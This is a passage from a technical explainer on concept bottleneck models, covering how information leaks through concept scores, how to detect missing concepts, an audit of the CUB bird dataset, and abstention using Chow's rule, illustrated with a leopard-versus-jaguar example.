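| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

Removing nine of the ten findings hardly increased the joint model's error. A model that graded arthritis using only one finding should have had an error close to that of predicting from the finding's true values, but the joint model's error was much lower, whichever finding was kept. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the joint model has no real concept bottleneck.

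They noted that sequential training gives the detector no incentive to learn the grade, and its errors were similar to those of the true values. But its errors were lower for nine of the ten findings, by up to 0.09, which is consistent with a small amount of leakage.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training leaks information. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a detector for the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so their true values could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. A second network given only the detector's two scores should therefore have been right half of the time at this task, but it was right 69% of the time.

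This happens because a detector's score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. An image that looks a little like a 4 scores slightly higher on "is a 4" than one that looks nothing like a 4, so the scores keep some information about how the images differ. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the images, and that direction alone separated odd from even digits with 86% accuracy.

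How much information leaks depends on choices unrelated to the concepts. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, with artificial data, the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy and the predicted ones 95.9%. When they mapped the scores to the range from 0 to 1, keeping the concepts, data and task the same, accuracy with the predicted concepts fell to 89.5%.

Mahinpei and colleagues' closest match to the big cats is an artificial task with one concept missing. Each example has three independent coordinates, and its class is "yes" if at least two are positive. The full set of concepts indicates whether each coordinate is positive, but they removed the third concept. The remaining two determine the class when they agree, which happens half of the time. When they disagree, both classes are equally likely. The accuracy ceiling is therefore 75%, although they give about 83% in their appendix.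 A network trained on the true values of the two concepts reached exactly 75%. Jointly trained CBMs with the same two concepts exceeded 90% for every $\lambda$ up to 0.1, but lost much of that advantage when $\lambda$ was large.

They then tested whether the scores for the other two concepts carried information about the missing one. Given one example with a positive third coordinate and one with a negative one, either concept's score ranked the pair correctly about 75% of the time (chance is 50%). With the complete list of concepts, the figure was still about 65%, so incompleteness makes leakage worse but isn't its only cause.

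Havasi and colleagues studied how leakage affects the concepts. On the bird photographs, using all 112 concepts, they lowered $\lambda$ in a joint model from 1 to 0.01. The share of photographs assigned the right species rose from 75.4% to 82.1%, while the share with all 112 concept values right fell from 47.7% to 0.1%. When a simulated person corrected the concepts, the joint models got worse at predicting species, and they still mislabelled birds after every concept was correct.

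The 0.1% exaggerates how bad the concept predictions are, because a single wrong value among 112 counts a photograph as a failure. A model can fail this test often and still get most individual values right. The joint bird model of Koh and colleagues got only 3.1% of individual concept values wrong, slightly fewer than their independent model. This experiment also used species-level labels, which are complete, so it shows leakage making up for features that the detector misread or could not see.

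Havasi and colleagues trained models on only some of the concept groups, such as wing colour or beak shape. Joint models with soft concepts outperformed hard ones, but adding an explicit path for unnamed information to the hard models eliminated the difference. This suggests that the joint models had been passing this unnamed information through their concept scores. Similarly, as Espinosa Zarlenga shortened the concept list for the bird photographs, independently trained models, which limit leakage, lost more accuracy than the others.

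### Measuring leakage

These experiments detect leakage by comparing accuracies, which works well when the experimenter knows what accuracy the true concepts allow. More recent work tries to quantify leakage. One published score, concept-task leakage, is based on the definition of task leakage. The version used in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calculates how much more information about the class a concept's predicted value carries than its true value, then divides that by the entropy of the class. Negative results count as zero.

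A companion score, inter-concept leakage, applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. It is calculated by taking the extra information that two predicted values carry about each other, compared with the two true values, and dividing it by the geometric mean of the predicted values' entropies.

Averages of these scores can be misleading. For the big cats, "long tail" has a concept-task leakage of $0.72/1.49$, or 0.49. If the other four concepts do not leak, the average over all five is 0.10, even though the leak in "long tail" supplies all the class information missing from the concept list.

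*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports averages in this range for four designs:

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (several numbers per concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model shows almost no leakage, but only because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the class prediction depends on the concepts. The table reports one training run per design, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

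Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, score the whole list at once. Their measure is

$$I(Y; \hat{C} \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat{C}, C),$$

the information about the class that the predicted concepts add for someone who already knows all the true ones. For the big cats it is 0.49 bits, exactly the uncertainty that the five concepts leave. To estimate it, one trains a classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, and checks how much smaller the second one's prediction loss is.

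This version has a direct connection to incompleteness. The predicted concepts come from the image, so they can't add more than the image itself could:

$$I(Y; \hat{C} \mid C) \le I(Y; X \mid C).$$

The right-hand side is the quantity that Espinosa Zarlenga uses to define an incomplete list. By this measure, only an incomplete list can leak, and it can leak at most the information it is missing. However, the measure does not capture the distortions that Havasi and colleagues found on the bird photographs. Since the species-level labels already determine the species, the predicted concepts add no information and the measure is zero, however poorly the scores match the concepts they are named after.

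Makonnen and colleagues tested their estimator mainly on artificial data in which they could set the amount of leakage. In nearly every configuration, the estimate fell when they reduced the true leakage. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, gave the most reliable results. Some estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be, because the classifiers failed to learn from the extra inputs. The estimator is better suited to comparing models than to measuring the exact number of bits leaked.

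### Accuracy from meaningless concepts

All of these measures need true concept labels. Many newer models have none, because they score each image by its similarity to a written phrase. A cruder test for such models is to replace the phrases with irrelevant ones. If accuracy stays about the same, the meaning of the original phrases can't have mattered much.

Mahinpei and colleagues tried an early form of this in 2021. They cut the space of digit images at random and called each side of a cut a concept. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time among 0, 1, 6 and 7.

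| Random concepts | Accuracy from true hard values | Accuracy from predicted soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The difference between the columns is leakage, and it grows with the number of concepts. The first column contains true values, so it is not leakage in the strict sense. It shows instead that the answers to enough yes-or-no questions carry some information about the class, even if nobody would think of asking those questions.

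*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) applied the idea to models built on CLIP, a network trained on paired images and text that turns each image or text into a list of 512 numbers. It used random phrases from an English dictionary as concepts for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The model was 89.8% accurate with 64 random phrases and 92.6% accurate with 512. A classifier trained directly on CLIP's numbers, without concepts, reached 94.6%.

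Linear algebra explains most of this. Let $z$ be the list of $d$ numbers for an image and let each row of a matrix $A$ hold the numbers for one phrase. The concept scores are $s = Az$. If there are at least $d$ phrases and $d$ of their rows are independent, $A$ has a left inverse $A^{+}$, so $z = A^{+}s$. Any linear classifier $Wz$ on the original numbers can then be rewritten as

$$Wz = (WA^{+})\,s,$$

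which is a linear classifier on the concept scores. The phrases could mean anything, because the label predictor simply undoes the translation. Wang and Paschke prove a version of this for random vectors, with a number of concepts proportional to $d$. The result for 64 phrases shows that far fewer can be enough when the classes are easy to tell apart.

Choosing relevant phrases as concepts adds little accuracy on easy tasks. With 60 concepts on CIFAR-10, random phrases gave 89.2% accuracy, and two published methods for choosing relevant ones gave 90.9% and 91.2%. The choice mattered more on the 200 bird species, where 400 random phrases gave 52.2% and 400 proposed by a language model gave 65.1%. Even the random phrases did far better than guessing, which would be expected to give 0.5%.

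To reduce leakage, Wang and Paschke arrange the classes in a tree and let each split use only its own small set of phrases. On CIFAR-10 this lowered the accuracy obtained with 60 random phrases to 76.5%, while relevant phrases still gave 91.6%. That is a real improvement, but 76.5% with random phrases means that information still leaks through the bottleneck.

When a concept-based model nearly matches an ordinary network, its concept list may separate the classes, or its concept scores may leak information that the list lacks. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two cases, so Saralajew and colleagues audited where the accuracy on bird photographs comes from.

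### How each kind of guess fails

Someone who knows the mix of species can predict that the base-rate guess will be wrong for 40% of spotted cats, and that all of the errors will be jaguars. But nobody can tell from the explanation for a particular photograph whether the guess is wrong.

There may be no errors to find with the leaking classifier, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth accepting when concepts are missing. But nobody can check why the classifier gets an answer right. If the tail score responds to the spots inside the rosettes, the classifier should work wherever those spots are visible, but if the score responds to the background, the classifier may fail on photos taken in a zoo.

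Suppose a new camera lowers every "long tail" score by 0.07. Leopards now score 0.86 and jaguars 0.74, so the leaking classifier calls every spotted cat a jaguar. It is wrong on 60% of them, for a loss of 6 per cat. The hard classifier still rounds both scores to yes, so the loss from its guess stays at 4. A user who checks the leaking classifier's concepts after the change will see that it still correctly reports a spotted coat and a long tail for every leopard.

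## How to tell that a concept is missing

When a CBM calls a jaguar a leopard, its list may lack a concept that separates the two species. The same mistake can also come from a poor detector, a wrong label, an obstructed view or a blurred photograph. Each cause needs a different remedy, so adding a concept won't always help.

### Five causes of one mistake

Suppose the makers of the big-cat classifier add a sixth concept, "spots inside the rosettes", which is yes for jaguars and no for leopards. The classifier can now separate the two species in principle, but it may still misclassify a particular jaguar. The table compares the original problem with four that can remain after the concept is added.

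| Cause | What went wrong | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | The list has only the original five concepts | The mistake survives the correction of every listed concept, but a zoologist can name the species from the photograph | Add a concept or a channel for unnamed information; until then, abstain or defer |
| Detector error | The spots are clear, but the detector outputs "no" | Correcting the value corrects the species | Improve the detector, or have a person check this concept |
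| Wrong concept label | The spots are clear, but an annotator recorded "no" | A second annotator looks at the same photograph and disagrees with the label | Relabel the photographs and retrain |
| Hidden feature | Long grass covers the coat, but the jaguar's broad head is visible | Annotators report that they cannot see the feature, and another photograph of the same animal shows it | Take another photograph, or defer to someone who can use other clues |
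| Unclassifiable image | The cat is a distant blur | Experts who see the whole image do no better than base rates | Abstain, or get evidence from outside the image, such as where the cat lives |

A sensible first check is whether a zoologist can identify the animal from the photograph. If not, no new concept or better detector will help. If so, the next step is to correct the concept values and see whether the predicted species changes.

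A detector that learns from wrong labels will reproduce them, so high accuracy against those labels doesn't show that it detects the concepts correctly. High accuracy on the class doesn't show this either. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that a jointly trained detector can help predict the class without detecting the concepts properly.

A mistake on one photograph can also have two causes. If long grass hides a cat's coat, adding the concept "broad head" could help identify the cat, so both the hidden coat and the missing concept contribute to the mistake. A pattern over many photographs is better evidence than a single mistake. A missing concept should produce errors between the same two species even in clear photographs, while a bad detector should produce errors for any species that its concept helps identify.

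### Comparing true concepts with an ordinary network

The main test for a whole dataset compares the accuracy of the CBM, a classifier trained on the true concept values, and an ordinary network trained without concepts, all on the same images. If the true-concept classifier is more accurate than the CBM, the detector is losing information. If the network is more accurate than the true-concept classifier, the images contain information about the class that the concept list leaves out. For the big cats with five concepts and a perfect detector, the CBM and the true-concept classifier both reach 80% and an ideal network reaches 100%, so the entire 20-point loss comes from the concept list.

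Feeding the true concept values to the CBM's own label predictor is quicker than training a new classifier, but the resulting accuracy can be too low after joint training because the label predictor learned from distorted concept scores.

Marcou and colleagues report all three accuracies for the full and shortened versions of AwA2 (animals) and CUB (birds):

| Dataset | Hard CBM | Linear classifier on true concepts | Ordinary network |
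|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2, 9 concepts | 68.2% | 76.2% | 92.5% |
| AwA2, 85 concepts | 92.3% | 100% | 92.9% |
| CUB, 22 concepts | 47.9% | 84.9% | 64.8% |
| CUB, 112 concepts | 69.6% | 100% | 68.6% |

The test works as intended on AwA2 with nine concepts. Using the true concepts scores 8 points higher than the CBM, and the network scores another 16 points higher. The test fails on CUB with 22 concepts, where using the true concepts still scores 20 points higher than the network even though 90 of the original concepts are missing.

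This happens because CUB's species-level labels give the classifier features that may not be visible in the photograph, which is the network's only input. The network's accuracy is also only a lower bound on what the photograph reveals, since a better network might do better. So if the network is more accurate than a classifier given the true concepts, that is evidence of a missing concept, but lower accuracy doesn't show that the list is complete.

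Species-level labels do allow a simpler check, which is to look for identical rows in the table of class profiles before training a model. If every species had its own profile, the true concepts could identify all of them. The 84.9% therefore suggests that some species share a profile across the 22 concepts, unless the linear classifier missed a distinction that a more flexible one would find. Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026), in *Continual Learning without Continual Training*, note that several handwritten letters in their data share the same concept values. Training on the concept labels does not teach a model to tell such letters apart.

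If the labels differ between photographs of the same class, it helps to collect the images that the network gets right and the true-concept classifier gets wrong, and count them by pair of classes. For the big cats with an ideal network, this would give 200 photographs, all of jaguars that the true-concept classifier labeled as leopards. A zoologist could look through them and name the feature missing from the list.

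Many newer models have no true concept values to test. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a "Goodness of Concepts" score for models that match images with written phrases. One version averages each concept's similarity scores over the images of a class and measures how selectively the concept set captures information about that class. The score is meant to expose concept lists prone to leakage, but averages of predicted scores can also contain leaked information. For example, averaging the leaking "long tail" scores would make leopards and jaguars look separable by a concept they share.

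### Robots with a known missing concept

In real datasets, nobody knows for certain which concepts are missing. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by using generated images of robots that belong to two invented types, Glorps and Drents. A known rule links a robot's body parts to its type, so the experimenters can leave out a relevant concept on purpose.

The robots' feet are pointy or flat, and each shape comes in five versions. The training images contain only six of the ten versions. The complete concept list records whether the feet are pointy. The incomplete list has a separate concept for each of the six versions, as annotators might write it if they had seen only the training images. In the test set, 40% of the robots have one of the other four versions. For these robots, the correct value of all six foot concepts is "no", so the list can't show whether the feet are pointy.

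| CBM accuracy | Complete list | Incomplete list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted concepts | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| All concepts corrected | 92.0% | 85.7% |
| Corrected, feet absent from training | 91% | 77% |
| Corrected, other robots | 93% | 92% |

An ordinary network reaches 88%. With the complete concept list, correcting the concepts raises the CBM above the network, as expected if the detector is causing the errors. One of its faults is that it recognises knees no better than chance. With the incomplete list, the CBM stays about 2 points below the network even when every concept is correct.

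The 2-point gap in average accuracy hides most of the loss on robots with unlisted feet, for which accuracy is 15 points lower than for the rest. Unfamiliar feet alone don't explain this loss, because with the complete concept list, accuracy on the same robots is almost as high as on the others. The main test should therefore compare accuracy within groups of images as well as overall.

The test also depends on who corrects the concepts. The experimenters compared a language model with a simulated expert, each right about 80% of the time. Averaged over the two lists, the expert's corrections gave the CBM 42% of the gain that perfect corrections gave, while the language model's gave 11%. The language model made most of its errors on knees, where the detector's output needed correcting. A corrector that shares the detector's weakness can make a detector error look like a missing concept.

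The same generator can vary the other causes separately. Experimenters can add errors to the concept labels, lower the resolution until a body part becomes invisible, or make the rule that assigns the types partly random. They then know the true cause and can check a diagnosis against it, which they can't do with photographs of birds or skin lesions. The robot images are much simpler than photographs, so the effects may not be the same size in real images.

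### What noisy labels hide

The main test assumes that the concept labels are correct, and wrong labels can skew its result in either direction. Suppose the big-cat list includes "spots inside the rosettes", but annotators record the wrong value for 20% of the leopards and 20% of the jaguars. The best rule based on these labels gets 400 of the 500 spotted cats right, so its accuracy on the full collection is 90%. An ideal network gets 100%, so the test shows a 10-point gap even though the list is complete. If the annotators are wrong 40% of the time, accuracy falls to 80%, the same as without the concept.

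Annotation errors can also hide a problem. Suppose the annotators copy each species' features from a field guide. Every jaguar is then marked "yes" for spots, even if grass covers its coat. A classifier given these labels as the true concepts scores 100%, although some photographs don't show the spots.

A gap can therefore result from either a missing concept or a badly labelled one, and the lack of a gap doesn't show that the concepts are visible. To find out, someone has to look again at a sample of the photographs.

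### The audit of CUB

CUB, the most important dataset in this field, has both kinds of label problem. *Measuring What Matters* surveyed 123 papers, and 72 of them used CUB. Saralajew and colleagues examined where concept-based models get their accuracy on it.

The species-level labels make the concept set look complete, but a detector can match every concept label by recognising the species and outputting that species' profile, without using any evidence from the wings or beak.

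When the comparison includes only the labels for individual photographs that annotators were most certain of, about 55% of all such labels, agreement rises only from about 82% to 84%. So the annotators' uncertainty explains little of the mismatch.

Saralajew and colleagues attribute the disagreements between annotators and species-level labels to hidden features, annotator mistakes, and majority voting, which erases differences within a species, such as those between males and females. In about 65% of the disagreements, the annotator marked a feature as present when the species-level label was "absent". Hidden features mostly cause the opposite disagreement, so they are probably not the main problem.

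A detector that reported only what is visible in each photograph would match the species-level labels about 82% of the time. The standard models in the audit matched them about 95% of the time, which they can only do by predicting features that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

Many published models identify more than 70% of the birds, while the best classifier using the true labels of individual photographs identified 37.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the published models usually learn from species-level labels. But a CBM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the individual labels still reached 58.2%, more than seemed possible with those labels.

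They call 37.5% the centre of a "reference band" rather than a strict upper bound, partly because the labels are noisy. An image model can also use graded evidence that a yes-or-no label leaves out, such as how curved a beak is. Some of the accuracy above 37.5% could therefore be legitimate.

To locate the extra accuracy, they trained simple linear classifiers on nothing but each model's concept scores. They did this for a CBM and for a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept internally by several numbers but shows the user a single score. With labels for individual photographs, the results were:

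| | Model's own prediction | From its concept scores | From scores rounded to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The CEM loses 15 points of accuracy when only its visible scores are available, so it relies partly on information that a user never sees. The CBM's accuracy comes almost entirely from its scores, so those scores contain more information about the species than the true concept labels do.

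The audit then tested how much this depends on how large an area of the photograph each score can use. An ordinary image network uses most or all of the picture, so its score for "red wing" can depend on the head or the background. Saralajew and colleagues replaced it with networks that compute each score from one small patch. They trained these networks only on species-level concept labels and again predicted the species from the scores.

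| Area available to each score | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 72% | 95.8% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 43% | 90.4% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 32% | 84.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 16% | 76.2% |

The drop in species accuracy from 72% to 43% suggests that much of the information about species comes from outside the patch that best shows a concept. Training the 33-pixel model on the class error as well raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%, a trade that joint training encourages.

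Saralajew and colleagues note that 43% is close to the reference band, as expected if the scores now contained only information about the concepts. But the match is loose. The same 33-pixel design reached only 25% when trained on the labels of individual photographs. Small patches also make real shapes and patterns harder to detect, so some of the lost accuracy was legitimate. They acknowledge, too, that changing the network may change more than the patch size.

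Even when a concept's score is based on a small patch of the image, the patch may be in the wrong place. With species-level labels, the patch that produced a head concept's score was close to the head 80% of the time, but the patch for a body concept was close to the body only 18% of the time. The head is often enough to identify the species, and the species determines all the other labels. Training with labels for individual photographs gave more balanced results, with 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

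The last test was to blur the part of the bird that a concept describes. In the 33-pixel model, the concept's score fell by 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1, 0.36 more than when the blur covered a random area. The CEM's score fell by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than with a random blur. Yet blurring the part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19% of cases, which its concept scores would barely explain.

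The audit gives strong evidence that the reported accuracy on CUB doesn't come from the named concepts alone. It can't show how much of the shortfall at 37.5% is due to missing concepts and how much to bad labels. Finding out would require having bird experts relabel a sample of photographs and then repeating the test.

### Uncertainty about the listed concepts

The tests so far need true concept values. A detector could instead output its uncertainty about each concept and the reason for it. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents CREDENCE, a method that does this for text. One of the paper's datasets contains restaurant reviews, with concepts for food, service, ambiance and noise.

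A score of 0.6 for "good service" can have two causes. The detector may have been trained on too few similar reviews, causing epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. Or the review may be so ambiguous that people disagree about it. This causes aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain however much data the detector had.

CREDENCE measures these separately. Five small detectors work on top of the same language model, with different settings so that they make different mistakes. The lowest and highest of their probabilities for a concept form an interval, such as 0.6 to 0.8, and the set of probabilities in that range is the "credal set" that gives the method its name. The variance between the five detectors measures the reducible uncertainty about concept $k$:

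$$U_{\text{epi}}^{(k)} = \operatorname{Var}_h\big[p_h^{(k)}\big],$$

where $p_h^{(k)}$ is the probability from detector $h$. A separate output, trained on disagreement between human annotators, estimates the irreducible part.

On the restaurant reviews, this second estimate had a correlation of up to 0.785 with the share of annotators who answered "unknown". Without the output trained on disagreement, the correlation fell to 0.356, so the method needs data on where people disagree. Disagreement among the detectors correlated much more weakly with wrong predictions, at about 0.3.

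Mukherjee and colleagues use the two estimates to decide what to do with each review:

| Reducible uncertainty | Irreducible uncertainty | Response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | Predict automatically | 78.8% |
| high | low | Collect more training data | 56.6% |
| low | high | Ask a person to review it | 85.7% |
| high | high | Abstain | 65.3% |

The classifier was more accurate on the reviews meant for a person than on those it would handle alone. The person's role here is to settle a matter of judgment, not to check the reviews where the classifier makes the most errors.

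CREDENCE can't directly reveal a concept that is missing from the list, because both of its uncertainty estimates cover only the listed concepts. Given a clear photograph of a jaguar and the original five concepts, all five detectors would agree that the coat is spotted and the tail is long, and so would human annotators. Both estimates would be close to zero, just as they are for a tiger. The classifier would then label all 200 jaguars as leopards without any warning.

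The method can still help by elimination. When both uncertainties are low, errors need some other explanation, and about 21% of the predictions for such reviews were wrong. A missing concept might explain some of these errors, since a diner may complain about the price, which isn't on the list of concepts. But wrong labels or a poor rule for combining the concepts would produce the same kind of error.

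### Contradictions between known concepts

The concepts on a list can sometimes reveal that another is missing. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies headlines that may be sarcastic. Positive and negative sentiment are opposites, so a feature that increases with one should decrease with the other. But the intensity of the sentiment increases with both. Positive and negative sentiment alone can't explain this, and the paper calls intensity a "frustrating" concept.

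Their measure compares the concepts that a CBM has learned with features that a sparse autoencoder extracts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks another network's internal activations into separate features without using human labels. Let $Z$ be the similarity between two known concepts, and let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the similarity of each to one of the extracted features. The three are frustrated if

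$$\operatorname{sign}(Z) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_1 S_2).$$

For the headlines, $Z$ is negative but $S_1 S_2$ is positive, since $S_1$ and $S_2$ are both positive, so the signs conflict. The score for a pair of concepts is the largest $|S_1 S_2|$ among the features that conflict with that pair. The similarities give more weight to directions that affect an ordinary network's prediction near its decision boundary. Plain geometric similarity did not reliably detect the conflicts.

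Parisini and colleagues also derived how much a missing concept costs in a simple model with normally distributed concepts and two classes. The class depends on whether an underlying score is positive. If $S$ is the variance of the part of that score that the known concepts can predict, and $N$ is the variance of the rest, the best possible accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{S/N}.$$

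When the two parts are equal, accuracy is 75%. A missing concept does less harm if the known concepts can partly substitute for it, which increases $S$. A frustrating concept can conflict with the known concepts and reduce $S$. On 600 artificial datasets, CBMs were less accurate with a frustrating concept than with a missing concept that fitted the known ones, while ordinary networks did about equally well in both cases.

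The evidence from real data is weaker. In the sarcasm task and in a task of telling gulls from terns in CUB, adding the frustrating concept to the list lowered the score for the other two. In both tasks, the p-value from ten overlapping training sets was 0.0488, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Parisini and colleagues had also chosen the missing concept in advance. They showed that adding it lowers the score, which is easier than finding a missing concept that is unknown.

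The measure would probably miss the problem with the big cats. Striped and spotted coats are opposites, and spots inside the rosettes occur only on spotted coats, so the three signs are consistent. The missing concept contradicts nothing on the list, yet without it the classifier gets all 200 jaguars wrong.

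## Abstaining from a prediction

If a list of concepts can't separate leopards from jaguars, a classifier can abstain on a spotted cat, meaning that it gives no class for that input. Someone must then do without the answer or get it another way, so abstaining only makes sense when a wrong answer is likely enough and harmful enough.

### Chow's rule

The usual rule for this decision comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the best design under those weights. Chow (1970) examined the trade-off between errors and rejections. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces the study of confidence-based abstention to both papers.

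Suppose a wrong answer costs $c_e$, abstaining costs $c_a$ and a right answer costs nothing. The most probable class for an input $x$ is wrong with probability

$$r(x) = 1 - \max_{y} P(y \mid x),$$

so answering costs $c_e\, r(x)$ on average, while abstaining always costs $c_a$. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

$$r(x) > \frac{c_a}{c_e}.$$

This is Chow's rule. For the big cats, a wrong species costs 10, as before. If abstaining costs 2, the threshold is 0.2. A classifier that uses only the concepts has no chance of error on a tiger and a 0.4 chance on a spotted cat, so it should name the 500 tigers and abstain on the 500 spotted cats. This lowers the average cost of a spotted cat from 4 to 2. Abstaining would be worthwhile at any cost below 4.

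The classifier doesn't need exact probabilities to decide whether to abstain. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with the same threshold of 0.2, where the decision is the same whether a class's true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

But the estimated chance of error has to fall on the right side of the threshold. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) points out that the optimal rule assumes complete knowledge of the true probabilities, so it ignores uncertainty from having too little data. Someone who has seen only three spotted cats, all of the same species, would estimate the chance of error at zero and never abstain. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and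 proposes a separate threshold for each class.

The best response also depends on how common jaguars are. These are the average costs per spotted cat:

| Response to every spotted cat | 10% jaguars | 40% jaguars | 80% jaguars |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leopard" | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| "Jaguar" | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Abstain | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Abstaining gives some protection if the mix changes after training, because it costs 2 per spotted cat whatever the mix.

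If only 10% of the spotted cats in the training data were jaguars, however, a classifier following Chow's rule would never abstain. The chance of error would be 0.1, so it would call every spotted cat a leopard and miss every jaguar. This policy gives the lowest average penalty if all mistakes are penalized equally. If the penalty for missing a jaguar were 30, answering "leopard" would have an average penalty of 3, and abstaining would again be better.

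### Coverage and selective accuracy

Two numbers describe a classifier that can abstain. Coverage is the share of inputs for which it gives a class, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. If $\bot$ stands for an abstention, they are

$$\text{coverage} = P(\hat{y} \neq \bot), \qquad \text{selective accuracy} = P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{y} \neq \bot).$$

With Chow's rule, the big-cat classifier has 50% coverage and 100% selective accuracy, compared with 100% coverage and 80% accuracy when it never abstains. A hard CBM with a perfect detector has few options in between, because it gives the same probability to every image with the same profile. To reach 90% selective accuracy, it would have to abstain on all the spotted cats or classify a random subset of them.

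Many systems set a target selective accuracy and answer as many inputs as they can while meeting it. This can lead to different decisions from Chow's rule. With a target of 80%, the big-cat classifier could answer every input, because its perfect accuracy on tigers would offset its 40% error rate on spotted cats.

### Certain of every concept, unsure of the class

A CBM can be unsure of a concept, or unsure which class goes with the concepts. Either can occur without the other:

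| | Species clear from the concepts | Species unclear from the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Every concept certain** | A tiger in full view: answer | A jaguar in full view: abstain |
| **Some concept uncertain** | A tiger whose tail is behind a tree: answer | A cat whose coat is in deep shadow: abstain, or have someone check the coat |

A rule that uses only the concept scores will abstain on the wrong photographs. It may reject the tiger with the hidden tail, even though the stripes identify the species, and it will accept the jaguar in full view, even though the concepts cannot separate jaguars from another class.

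Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso (2022) built a rule of this kind in *Learn to explain yourself, when you can*. Their detector predicts the concepts and also predicts the class directly from the image. If the highest concept score is above 0.75, the label predictor uses the concepts to choose the class. Otherwise the classifier abstains from explaining and outputs the direct prediction.

The highest score is a sensible measure of confidence on Lockhart and colleagues' data, where exactly one concept is true of each image, such as which digit it shows. It doesn't work for the big cats because every animal has four legs, so at least one score is always close to 1 and the switch never triggers. A stricter rule that required confidence in all five concepts would not trigger the switch on a clear photograph of a jaguar either. Switching could help here, because the direct prediction uses the whole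 image and could tell the two species apart. Lockhart and colleagues designed the method for a different problem, in which many training images lack concept labels.

CREDENCE, Mukherjee and colleagues' method for measuring concept uncertainty, also misses cases where every concept is certain but the species is still unclear. It can convert its probability intervals into upper and lower bounds on each class score, but these bounds coincide when every concept is certain.

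### Leakage can prevent abstention

Chow's rule uses the class probabilities, so a classifier with hard concepts abstains on a clear photograph of a jaguar. Leakage can prevent this. The leaking classifier described earlier used small differences in the "long tail" score to give the right species a probability of 0.95. Its estimated chance of error is 0.05, well below the threshold, so it always answers. That is the right decision as long as the tail scores stay as they were in training.

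Suppose a new camera lowers every tail score by 0.07, as before. Leopards now score 0.86, just below the cutoff of 0.87. If the label predictor applies a logistic function to the weighted score, it gives these leopards a 0.62 chance of being jaguars. With that much uncertainty, a classifier using Chow's rule abstains on them, which limits the average loss to 1.2 per spotted cat instead of 6.

With a drop of 0.12, abstention no longer helps. Leopards now score 0.81, the same as jaguars in training, so the classifier labels them jaguars with 95% confidence. The loss is back to 6 per spotted cat. *Measuring What Matters* tests both leakage and abstention, but on different tasks, so it doesn't show how often leakage makes a classifier too confident to abstain.

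### Conceptual safeguards

*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) presents an abstention system designed for CBMs. When the classifier abstains, a person can confirm some of its concepts, which may make it confident enough to predict a class.

The system uses independent training because confirming a concept replaces its score with 0 or 1, which would remove any leaked information the label predictor relied on. *Measuring What Matters* shows this effect in models that learned from automatically labelled concepts. Rounding the models' own concept scores to 0 or 1 lowered accuracy by about as much as replacing them with the true values. Rounding doesn't change which concepts a model predicts are present, so the models must have relied on the exact scores.

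For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a jaguar?", let $\bar{y}$ be the estimated probability of yes. A component called the selection gate turns it into an answer:

$$\varphi_\tau(\bar{y}) = \begin{cases} \text{no} & \text{if } \bar{y} < \tau \\ \bot & \text{if } \tau \le \bar{y} \le 1-\tau \\ \text{yes} & \text{if } \bar{y} > 1-\tau \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.2$, this is Chow's rule for the costs in the example. A clear photograph of a spotted cat has $\bar{y} = 0.4$, so the gate abstains.

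The gate comes with a guarantee: if $\bar{y}$ is calibrated, selective accuracy is at least $1-\tau$. Calibrated means that among all images with an estimate of $t$, the true answer is yes for a share $t$. The proof splits the answers into yes and no:

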